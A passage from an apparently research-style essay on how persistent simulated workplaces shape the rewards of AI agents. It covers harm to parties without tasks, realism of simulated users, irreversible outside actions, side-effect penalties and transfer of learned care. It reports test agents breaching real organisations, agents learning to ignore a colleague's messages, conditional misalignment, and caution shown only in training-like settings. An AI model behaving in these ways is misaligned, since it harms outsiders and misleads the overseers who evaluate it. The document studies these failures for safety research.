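4. Does the party's loss lower a reward that the agent learns from?

If the trainer relies on later tasks to reveal damage, the answer to the fourth question is normally yes only when the answers to the other three are yes. A trainer who checks for damage directly can skip the second and third questions, because the check measures the loss before the next task begins.

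The table applies the questions to a persistent simulation of the small firm, with a shared drive, an accounts program and email. A simulated office manager assigns every task, and simulated colleagues reply to messages. The simulation includes nobody outside the firm, and no grader checks for damage.

| Party and example of harm | State in the environment? | Does it persist? | Does the party act? | Does the loss reach a reward? |
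|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager: the agent deletes a budget she will need | Yes | Yes | Yes, she assigns a task that needs it | Yes, if that task fails |
| Colleague: the agent deletes a designer's drafts from the shared drive | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, by asking where they are | No, her question isn't a task |
| Customer: the agent bills her twice | The bill is, her bank account isn't | The bill does | No | No |
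| Competitor: the agent publishes a false claim about its prices | No | No | No | No, and extra sales might even raise a reward |
| Member of the public: the agent makes a job applicant's details visible to all staff | The details are, the applicant isn't | Yes | No, he never finds out | No |
| Open-source maintainer: the agent sends her a mistaken bug report | No | No | No | No |
| Regulator: the agent deletes records that the firm must keep | The records are, the inspector isn't | Yes | No, the inspection would come after the chain ends | No |
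| Future employee: the agent leaves folders that nobody can follow | The folders are | Until the chain ends | No, she hasn't joined yet | Only if the muddle spoils a task first |

### Present but without a task

The designer's position is the most instructive. Her files are on the drive, her name is on the staff list, and she answers messages. Her loss still has no effect on training, because nobody assigns the agent a task on her behalf. The reward that an agent can expect to lose later by harming someone is roughly

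$$\text{expected lost reward} = n \times p \times r$$

Here $n$ is the number of later tasks that serve the party's interests, $p$ is the chance that such a task needs what the agent damaged, and $r$ is the reward the agent loses when a task needs it. For the designer, $n$ is 0, so the result is 0 whether she loses an afternoon's sketches or a year's work.

The formula also has no term for how much anyone suffers. If the missing budget makes a task fail, the agent loses the same reward whether the office manager is mildly annoyed or loses her job. Later tasks therefore protect each person in proportion to the work that person assigns the agent, which may have little to do with how badly the agent could hurt them.

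The designer might write to the agent and ask for her drafts. Simulated colleagues can respond in ways nobody scripted. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes one in TheAgentCompany that unexpectedly answered an agent with a question. But if the designer's message affects the agent only by using up some of its turns, training could teach the agent to avoid her messages, because muting her would work as well as protecting her files.

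Another way to include people who assign no tasks is to keep the firm's accounts running, so that the firm loses revenue when a customer leaves. Such environments seem to be rare. *MiniCorp* (2026) observes that even workplace benchmarks based on real professional work have no lasting firm or economic ledger. But a ledger would count only harms that cost the firm money, and it would record a successful lie about a competitor as a gain.

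### How simulated people react to bad service

Adding simulated people could change some of the "no" answers about acting on harm to "yes", but this helps only if they react somewhat like real people. Most of the evidence concerns customers in short conversations, so it applies only indirectly to colleagues who share a drive for months.

In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. At up to three points in a conversation, Chen gave a language model the exchange so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. Chen then used another prompt to have a model rate the real and simulated messages on the same five-step scale, from resisting to deciding to buy.

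The simulated messages averaged 0.09 steps closer to buying than the real ones for people who eventually paid, and 0.40 steps closer for people who didn't. Real non-buyers were resisting in 25.1% of the messages compared, but their simulated versions were resisting in 13.5%. Telling the model that it could be impatient or uninterested cut the average error to about a fifth of its original size. But the gap between the two groups hardly changed, because the model now made future buyers too reluctant.

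A similar error would matter in training, although resisting a sales pitch isn't the same as objecting to damage. Suppose an agent gains 0.08 in reward from the effort it saves by billing without checking for duplicates, and loses 0.40 for each customer who objects. If 25.1% of double-billed customers object, the expected penalty is 0.10, so checking gives the higher reward. If only 13.5% object, the expected penalty is 0.054, and training favours skipping the check.

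Real customers can also be hard to learn from. Many non-buyers in these conversations said they were busy and then went silent. A customer who leaves without complaining gives the agent no signal unless the environment records the lost business.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulated customers. The people and the models played the same roles with the same agent in 165 airline and shopping tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The table shows how often several features appeared in messages from people and from GPT-4o, an older model.

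| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People used more accusatory language, while simulated customers tended to politely suggest trying something else. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues also combined their measures into a 100-point index of similarity to people. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Revised instructions meant to make one model more realistic lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

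Even a realistic complaint would affect training only if the reward reflected it. τ-bench gives a reward of 1 or 0 by comparing the final database with one expected result. The people who took part in the conversations judged 70.6% of those with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. Known errors in the benchmark may affect these figures, and the participants were playing assigned roles, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Even so, the reward missed much of what mattered to them.

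Simulated customers can make an agent's job either easier or harder than real ones do. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On the hardest shopping tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On moderately difficult tasks, its success rate fell from 60% with simulated customers to 39.0% with Americans. The simulation's average error was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An environment could therefore be accurate about harm to one group of customers and misleading about harm to another.

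A more direct test is to make the service worse on purpose and see how people respond. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with either a helpful assistant or a deliberately confusing one. Frustration scores were higher with the confusing assistant (0.16 versus 0.06), and satisfaction scores were lower (0.23 versus 0.38). All three kinds of simulated shopper differed noticeably from people, but the two that drew on real conversations adapted to the confusing assistant more realistically than the one that had only written instructions.

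The equivalent test for leftover damage would remove a file from a shared drive and compare how many real and simulated employees noticed, how long they took, and whether they told anyone.

### Memory and trust

An employee can't notice that a file is missing unless she remembers that it existed. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models. On average, people could repeat a sequence of up to 6.88 digits, while every model could repeat 20. Asking the models to imitate people with limited memories usually made little difference, but letting a model keep only four short notes brought its scores closer to human ones.

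A model can score about as well as people do while making different mistakes. In *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators*, Leong, Tomlin and Linzen (2026) had 201 adults listen to short passages about invented objects and then answer questions about them. Participants got 46.7% of the questions exactly right. Repeating each fact raised this by 10.6 percentage points, and adding a passage about a similar object lowered it by 5.2. Some of the 27 models matched these results when the software limited their memory, but none had difficulty with the same questions as the participants.

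The models mostly left out true statements. People did that too, but they also chose at least one false statement in 28.7% of their answers. A designer may therefore wrongly remember saving her drafts in another folder and blame herself when they disappear. She may also accuse the agent of deleting a file that never existed, similar to the false accusations in CAVE-Bench.

People who trust an agent may not look for damage at all. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants tended to rely on AI advice from the start, with a rate of 83% in one experiment. Their reliance fell only when feedback showed them the adviser's mistakes. An office manager who gets no such feedback about her drive may keep trusting an agent that has been deleting invoices for months.

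Models can be poor substitutes for people here as well. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) used models to simulate the participants in an earlier study, in which 50 people saw the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look it up themselves. When the wording was confident, people relied on the AI between 83% and 90% of the time, depending on the subject. One simulated participant never relied on it, and another almost always did. The closest match was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. All the models were fairly old and openly available, so newer ones might do better.

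Newer models may check others' work too often. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) put seven models in situations where they had to decide whether to rely on a partner, test the partner's work or help. In 32 situations, testing wasn't worthwhile. Claude Sonnet 5 tested anyway in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26, although GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly optimal decisions throughout. The study didn't include people for comparison, but a simulated colleague who behaved like Sonnet would probably find more damage than a busy person would.

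A simulated colleague that has an excellent memory and checks everything could help training, because it would expose damage sooner and make the damage easier to trace to the action that caused it. But it would be a bad guide to how much damage real staff would catch. An overly patient colleague would not help training in this way, because excessive patience weakens the signal that training needs.

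Simulated people can also fail in ways that the agent's reward doesn't show. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tests whether simulated users follow their own instructions, which may forbid them to give away information or invent facts. They broke these instructions in nearly a quarter of the conversations where the agent succeeded, and the most common fault hardly affected the agent's reward.

There is less evidence about simulated colleagues. In *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), users of a team simulator noticed generic replies and actions that seemed to contradict one another. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes a simulated company of 11 agents in six departments and acknowledges that the simulation leaves out people's preferences, informal norms and messy records. These omissions matter for side effects. For example, everyone in an office may know not to touch the designer's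 folder in the week before a brochure goes to print, even though no written policy says so.

Developers could check simulated employees against real ones over time. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) proposes comparing the two groups' average psychological states, how much those states vary within a person, how they change together and how gradually they develop. It still recommends trials with real employees, because simulation can only make a failed trial less likely.

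### Messages, posts and payments

Some of the agent's actions change systems that no snapshot covers. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an action irreversible if the software running the agent can't restore the previous state by itself. The software can undo a change to a local file if it has a recent copy, but it can't take back an email or a public post, or recover a file the agent deleted from somebody else's server.

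*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classes a draft for a person to review as fully reversible, a message to a customer as hard to reverse, and a payment or regulatory filing as irreversible. But whether a payment can be undone also depends on the payment system. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) points out that a mistaken transfer can often be reversed in conventional finance, while nobody can reverse a completed blockchain transaction. Even in conventional finance, a reversal requires someone outside the training environment to cooperate.

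Restoring a snapshot can make such harm worse. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) analyses what happens when a system erases its record of an action whose outside effect remains. For example:

1. The training software saves a snapshot of the firm's computers.
2. The agent emails a real customer to say that her bill is overdue.
3. A machine fails, and the software restores the snapshot.
4. The restored email program has no record of the message.
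5. The agent sends the reminder again.

The customer now has two reminders, but the environment's records show only one. A grader that checks the sent folder for duplicates would find none.

*Belayer*, the recovery system for training runs, excludes writable remote services and folders shared with the host machine from its guarantee. It treats the model's actions as untrusted, so it assumes that the sandbox prevents the agent from writing to anything outside. In one of its tests, a failure probability of 0.5% disrupted about 9% of attempts, because each attempt had many steps. At that rate, a pass of 12,800 attempts would need about 1,150 recoveries, and any of them could repeat an outside action.

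Training runs the same task several times, so it repeats the agent's actions on outside people and systems even when nothing fails. If eight attempts at a task each send a reminder to the same real customer, she gets eight reminders. Resetting the firm's drive between attempts lets the agent's attempts be compared fairly, but it doesn't undo the reminders she has already received.

According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), rollback is the rarest capability in systems for long-running agents, and undoing an external effect such as a payment is even rarer. Even a hard reset of a phone used by Beechey and colleagues would leave a social media post online.

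The outside world is persistent in the strongest sense, because no trainer can reset it. But this doesn't make the agent careful, because the people who read its false posts don't affect its reward.

### Harm to organisations outside a test

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had reached the systems of real organisations. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers a July attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic said in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

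The affected organisations were real, the effects outlasted the tests, and Hugging Face acted on the harm. But a test normally scores only what the agent does on its assigned problem, so harm to an outside organisation would not have changed the score. Anthropic's disclosure also came at least three months after the earliest of its evaluations, too late to affect a reward calculated at the end of an episode. These cases show that such harm can fall on organisations that had no part in the test, and that the developer may not be the first to notice, but they don't show how often it occurs.

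### Slow, diffuse and legal harm

A chain of tasks may end long before anyone discovers the damage. If the tax office can ask for an invoice for up to six years, and the agent does ten tasks each working day, the chain would need about 15,000 tasks to cover that period. A designer can cover more time by leaving out detail. According to *MiniCorp*, agents in a benchmark called EnterpriseArena must keep a company in business for 132 months, but inside an abstract financial model. Such a model can show a company running out of money but can't show an agent losing an invoice, because it has no drive where invoices are stored.

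A future employee can suffer from many small changes, none of which is worth a complaint on its own. The agent might give each project folder a name that makes sense only to someone who remembers the task. The agent and the office manager can still find everything, but someone who joins a year later could need weeks to understand the drive. By then, no training run would connect her lost time to the folder names.

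Harm can also be spread across so many agents that no single environment contains a noticeable amount. Suppose agents at 2,000 firms each send an open-source maintainer one mistaken bug report a month, and each report takes 15 minutes to dismiss. Dismissing them all would take 500 hours a month, about three full-time jobs, and she might stop accepting reports from anyone. A simulation of one firm would include only one report and 15 lost minutes a month. Penalizing the agent for just those 15 minutes would be too lenient, because it would ignore the risk that the maintainer stops accepting reports.

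Legal harm may remain after the agent has undone its changes. If it makes job applicants' home addresses visible to all staff and restores the permissions an hour later, the final state is correct, but the firm may still have broken the law, and an applicant may have lost control of private information even if nobody misused it.

A simulated regulator could look for such changes in a complete log, but its designers would have to turn the law into checks. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* warns that its approval tasks, which draw on selected policies, may not reflect how ambiguous real rules are or how much they differ between jurisdictions. An agent could satisfy the simulated regulator and still break a rule that the designers misunderstood.

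### What trainers can do about it

Trainers can simulate more of the missing parties, using simple programs for some and language models for others. A short program could compare a customer's bills with her orders, object to any duplicate, and stop buying if nobody corrected it within a week. This would take less compute and be more predictable than having a language model play the customer. A language model would be more useful for harms that take judgment to recognise, such as an insulting email, but its reactions would need checking against those of real people. In either case, the simulated customer's objection has to lower the agent's reward for training to discourage the harm.

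Giving absent parties their own tasks or graders makes the agent's reward depend directly on how its actions affect them. Suppose the agent must make sure every customer has received this month's bill. Checking the sent folder takes time, so the agent succeeds 90% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.90. Resending every bill always succeeds and earns 1.00, but 40 customers get a second bill. A customer grader that subtracts 0.005 per duplicate would reduce the reward for resending to 0.80, which is less than the reward for checking.

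As with probes, the size of the penalty matters. If only ten customers got a second bill, resending would earn 0.95 and again be the better-rewarded choice. A trainer could raise the penalty or give no reward to any attempt that bills someone twice. Withholding all reward prevents the agent from trading one customer's loss against everyone else's convenience, but almost every attempt might earn 0 early in training.

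A grader for another party also has to distinguish wrongful harm from losses that come with ordinary work. A competitor loses sales when the firm writes a better product description, and a supplier loses money when the office manager negotiates a lower price. If the grader penalised every loss, the agent would learn to do these jobs badly. The competitor's grader should penalise false claims but not lost sales.

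Connecting the agent to live services replaces simulated customers and regulators with real ones. It also creates risks for people who may never have agreed to take part, and running many attempts at each task multiplies those risks. Even then, it answers only the first two questions. A real maintainer might ignore a mistaken bug report, or complain to someone who can't change the agent's reward. The trainer would still face the difficulty of collecting reports of harm, and would also be responsible for the harm.

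Willing participants provide better evidence. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and difficult tasks from each area of work. To study side effects, some participants could play colleagues who share a drive with the agent but don't assign it any tasks. Asking them afterwards what they had lost would reveal harms that the simulated staff never mentioned.

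Blocking all outside actions, as *Belayer* assumes, is the safest choice while an agent is learning. But an agent that can never send an email gets no practice in deciding which emails to send. A mock outbox would provide that practice. The agent writes and sends messages as usual, but the software holds them inside the environment so that nobody outside receives them, and graders read them on behalf of the recipients. Restoring a snapshot also restores the outbox.

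This combination seems the best default for harms that somebody can foresee. It lets customers and other outsiders directly affect the reward without using them as test subjects. It does little to prevent slow, diffuse harms, for which limiting the agent's permissions is probably more reliable than a reward. For example, a firm could prevent its agent from deleting financial records or sending bug reports to outside projects without approval.

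A person who reviews an AI's drafts before they go out can stop an irreversible mistake, but people who trust the AI from the start may not read the drafts carefully. A firm could test this by occasionally adding a draft with a known mistake, such as a duplicate bill, and recording whether the reviewer catches it.

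## Whether care learned in the environment carries over beyond it

No simulated firm can include everyone an agent will later deal with. A persistent environment therefore protects people outside it only if the agent applies what it learned to people and systems it never encountered in training. An agent that stops deleting invoices could have learned any of several rules, and training rewards them equally as long as they lead to the same actions.

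### Three rules that fit the same training

Suppose training has worked. Asked to free up space, the agent now sorts through the shared drive, deletes old installers and duplicate videos, and leaves last year's invoices alone. It might be following any of these rules:

- **File-type rule:** don't delete invoices or files that look like them.
- **Future-use rule:** keep whatever a later task may need.
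- **Ownership rule:** leave other people's things alone unless they have agreed to the change.

The invoices are financial records, later tasks need them, and they are in the bookkeeper's care, so all three rules protect them. In the earlier example of a clean-up followed by 20 tasks, an agent earns 18.90 under any of these rules.

Now the firm asks the agent to upload a brochure to a printing company's server. The server is full, and the agent's login happens to let it delete other people's files. If the agent makes as much room as its rule allows, the results differ:

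| File on the printer's server | File-type rule | Future-use rule | Ownership rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The printer's invoices | Keeps | Deletes | Keeps |
| Another customer's artwork | Deletes | Deletes | Keeps |
| The printer's page template, which the agent needs next week | Deletes | Keeps | Keeps |
| The firm's own outdated proofs | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |

The agent with the future-use rule deletes the printer's invoices because none of its own tasks will ever need them.

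More varied task chains would help separate the file-type rule from the future-use rule, since a task would eventually need a file that looks nothing like an invoice. But they wouldn't favour the ownership rule over the future-use rule. Those two rules differ mainly on someone else's files that no later task needs, and deleting such files never lowers a later reward.

Respecting other people's property can lower an agent's later reward. Suppose that in one clean-up in ten, the agent can free the required 20 gigabytes only by deleting a colleague's unneeded files. An agent that respects ownership fails that task, which lowers its reward by an average of 0.1 per clean-up. Training on later reward alone would then discourage the agent from respecting ownership. An authorisation check could reverse this by penalising the deletion directly.

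### Learning what survives

Agents can learn to depend on the kind of persistence they trained with. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on recorded solutions to problems that agents solve by writing Python. In the persistent setting, the program's variables (the values it holds in memory) survive from one turn to the next. In the stateless setting, the software clears them after every turn but keeps progress on the task. One copy trained on solutions recorded in the persistent setting and another on stateless solutions to the same problems, and the researchers tested both copies in both settings.

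In the main task, the agent inspects items with hidden properties and picks the most valuable set that stays under a weight limit. The table shows the average score as a share of the best possible value, with limits of 80 and 25 tool calls per turn.

| Training | Persistent test, 80 calls | Stateless test, 80 calls | Persistent test, 25 calls | Stateless test, 25 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
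| Stateless | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Each copy did better in the setting it had trained in. With a limit of 80 calls, the persistence-trained agent lost some quality when its variables vanished, and it used 4.4 times as much text because it kept rebuilding its records. With a limit of 25, its inspection was cut off partway, the reset erased the partial list, and the agent usually started over. It averaged 681 inspection calls per problem but looked at only about 26 different items.

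The researchers then kept the variables whenever the limit interrupted a turn. This closed only about 17% of the gap in quality, with a wide margin of error. Telling the agent which variables had been kept made it start over less often but didn't improve its scores. The instructions still described a stateless setting, which may have confused the agent. In two other kinds of task, the tighter limit had no detectable extra effect on the mismatched agent.

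An agent trained on a persistent drive could make a similar mistake with files. If temporary folders always survived in training, it might save the only copy of a report in one, then lose it at a firm whose software empties those folders every night. But the experiment tested assumptions about what lasts rather than care, since the variables belonged to the agent and losing them harmed nobody else. The agents also learned by imitation, and the variables had to last only from turn to turn within one problem.

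### SafeLife and penalties on new tasks

Research on transferring side-effect penalties began in a much simpler setting, a game that Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced in *SafeLife 1.0*. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, so removing one cell can change a pattern some distance away. The agent earns points for removing red cells or building patterns on blue squares. Green patterns don't affect its reward, and the test is whether it leaves them alone. The software measures damage by comparing the final positions of green cells with and without the agent.

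Wainwright and Eckersley ruled out any training penalty that singles out green cells. An agent trained with one could learn to protect green cells and nothing else, which would be the game's version of the file-type rule. Their simple penalty applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, except the agent and its goals.

The table shows results from levels where the agent had to remove red cells. Some levels also contained yellow patterns that grow at random. All scores run from about 0 to 1.

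| Levels | Penalty per changed cell | Task performance | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | None present |
| Static | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | None present |
| With random growth | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| With random growth | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |

Random variation alone gives a yellow score of about 0.1, so the agent without a penalty did little or no damage to the yellow patterns. The penalised agent did a great deal of damage, although the penalty made the agent somewhat more careful in a static environment. In the changing environment, new growth counted as a departure from the starting state, and removing that growth reversed the penalty. This is an interference incentive like the one Krakovna and colleagues described.

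Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, penalised changes in what the agent could still achieve:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\big|Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for action $a$ in state $s$. $Q(s,a)$ estimates how well the agent could pursue an unrelated goal after taking that action, $Q(s,\varnothing)$ is the same estimate after doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The unrelated goal came from a neural network trained to compress views of the game into a single number, so nobody told the agent that green cells mattered.

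In building tasks with random growth, the penalised agent did 39% as much damage as an ordinary agent and earned 111% as much reward. It did 28% as much damage in an easy static building task and 63% in a harder one, where it also earned less reward. In a removal task, the penalty prevented only about a quarter of the damage.

Turner and colleagues tuned the method on one task and reused the settings on the others, so the penalty carried over to some extent, but they didn't test whether the agents' caution did. In the main comparison, the agents trained on each type of task and were tested on the same levels. Damage tended to rise with the number of training levels, although the penalised agents always did less damage than ordinary ones, even when every episode used a new level.

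A test closer to the question here comes from Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*. They trained a separate safety agent whose only reward came from avoiding damage. While the main agent learned its task, training also penalised it for choosing actions differently from the safety agent:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \beta \times \text{distance between the two agents' choices}$$

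Training minimizes the total loss, and $\beta$ sets how much weight the safety agent's choices get. Miret and colleagues then used a safety agent trained on removing cells in static levels, without further training, to guide an agent learning to build in changing levels. They also transferred a safety agent from building in static levels to removal in changing levels. On 100 levels not used in training, the transferred safety agents did about as well as ones trained for the new task, though agents learning to build in changing levels finished sooner with a safety agent trained for that task.

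Knowledge of which actions do damage can therefore carry over from one task to another. But both tasks belonged to the same game, with the same rules and signal for damage. The main agent also had the safety agent's guidance throughout its training on the new task, so the experiment doesn't show how it would behave on an unfamiliar task without that guidance. For an office agent, such guidance would be like help from a colleague who already knows which of the firm's files are fragile.

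### Why variety might teach a general habit

An agent that trains on one drive can earn full reward by learning which folders matter there. If it trained across a thousand firms with different file names, languages and software, it would need an enormous list of protected folders, and learning any one entry would raise its reward at only one firm. Finding out who uses a file before deleting it would help at all of them, so training might reinforce that habit long before the agent learned the whole list.

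Some evidence suggests that narrow training can change behaviour more widely, but it concerns bad behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used three tests of deception to compare models that had learned to exploit flaws in the grading of coding tasks, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, with models that had not. It found what it calls suggestive evidence that undesirable behaviour had spread beyond coding. If cheating in one kind of task can make a model less honest in others, learning to be careful at a thousand firms might make it more careful at the next one. But good habits may not spread in the same way, and deceptive answers are very different from side effects such as deleted files.

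A more convincing experiment would train agents for equal lengths of time on one, ten, a hundred and a thousand simulated firms. If the optimistic argument is right, agents trained on more firms will do less damage to kinds of property that none of those firms contained. Damage rose when agents trained on more SafeLife levels, but this is weak evidence against the argument because total training time stayed the same, so the agents had less practice on each level.

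Even then, the general habit might be the future-use rule, and the agent would still delete the other customer's artwork from the printer's server.

### Why care might stay tied to training

The pessimistic argument is that the agent learns which losses count and where, so anything it learned about invoices, bookkeepers or a particular file system might not affect how it behaves on a stranger's server.

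Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that a model's behaviour can depend closely on reminders of its training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and programming answers with hidden security flaws. Models trained only on the flawed code give hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. GPT-4o trained on the mixture gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions. But when instructed to write each answer as a Python string, a model whose training data was 20% flawed code gave bad answers 22.3% of the time.

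Reminders of fish had a similar effect in another experiment, where 20% of the training data consisted of poisonous fish recipes and the rest of harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no bad answers to users who said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. Further training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations didn't reliably fix the problem in models trained on flawed code. They could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a question contained reminders of code.

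These models learned from examples rather than reward, and Dubiński and colleagues measured the models' text rather than any damage they caused. The results still suggest that care could also depend on context. An agent might be careful when a drive resembles those in its training and careless when it doesn't.

Even small differences between environments may keep learned care from carrying over. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT?* (2026) tested agents in 16 environments after making minor changes to the interface, such as how the agent refers to its tools, but keeping the tasks the same. Agents fine-tuned on recorded task solutions did much worse after the changes, while the performance of models without that training stayed largely stable. The tests measured success rather than damage, but an agent that has learned to be careful with one delete command may similarly not be careful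 with another that has a different name.

An agent that can recognise training could be careful only where it expects a penalty. This could happen without any plan to deceive. If penalties always come with unusually polite colleagues and tidy folder names, training could make the agent's caution depend on those signs. Researchers could test for this by giving an agent the same task twice, once in an environment that looks like training and once in a version made to look like a live company. If the agent did more damage in the second, its caution would depend at least partly on how the environment looks.

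### Holding out one kind of party

An experiment could test the two arguments against each other by counting some parties' losses in training and then measuring how much the agent damages a party whose losses never counted. Suppose every simulated firm has a bookkeeper, a designer, a customer and a supplier, and shares its server with a neighbouring business. All five own files that the agent could damage during ordinary work, and damaging them sometimes makes that work easier.

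1. Researchers train a "partial" agent on task chains in which everyone except the neighbour assigns later tasks that need their files. The neighbour's files are on the server, but no task or grader depends on them.
2. From the same starting model, they train a "control" agent with a reset before every task, so that leftover damage never affects its reward.
3. They train a "full" agent on chains in which the neighbour assigns tasks too.
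4. They put all three agents in new firms, give them the same work, and compare the neighbour's files before and after. The result of this comparison never affects any agent's reward.

If $D$ is the share of test runs in which an agent damages the neighbour's files, the amount of transfer is

$$T = \frac{D_{\text{control}} - D_{\text{partial}}}{D_{\text{control}} - D_{\text{full}}}$$

A value of 1 means counting the other parties' losses protects the neighbour as well as counting the neighbour's own losses would, and a value of 0 means it doesn't protect the neighbour at all. The table gives three invented results.

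| Result | Control | Partial | Full | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care carries over | 20% | 6% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Care stays with the counted parties | 20% | 19% | 4% | 0.06 |
| Damage shifts to the neighbour | 20% | 28% | 4% | −0.50 |

The last result is plausible because the partial agent still needs disk space after it has learned to spare everyone's files except the neighbour's, which are the only ones it can delete without losing reward.

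The neighbour's files should include invoices the agent will never need, a template it will need later, and holiday photographs. An agent that spares only the invoices is probably following the file-type rule, and one that spares only the template is probably following the future-use rule. An agent that spares all three has learned something closer to respect for ownership. Half of the tests should use unfamiliar tool names and folder layouts, in case the agent is careful only when the setting resembles training.

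The three agents also need to be about equally successful at their work. In one type of SafeLife level, Miret and colleagues found that an agent with an ordinary penalty caused very little damage because it hardly acted. An office agent that refused every clean-up would likewise score very well on protecting the neighbour.

The agent's care seems most likely to carry over only in part. The agent would probably spare files that resemble those it learned to protect, and perhaps files it expects to need. Sparing the photographs would not increase its later reward, so if it did spare them, that would be good evidence that it had formed a general habit.

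Detecting a fall in damage from 20% to 15% would take about 900 test runs per agent, by the same standard as the earlier comparison of careful and careless chains. But those runs would show only how one trained model behaves, and another round of training might turn out differently, so the researchers would need to train each kind of agent several times. They should also hold out a different party each time, because a neighbour whose files happened to look like the supplier's would make transfer seem stronger than it is.
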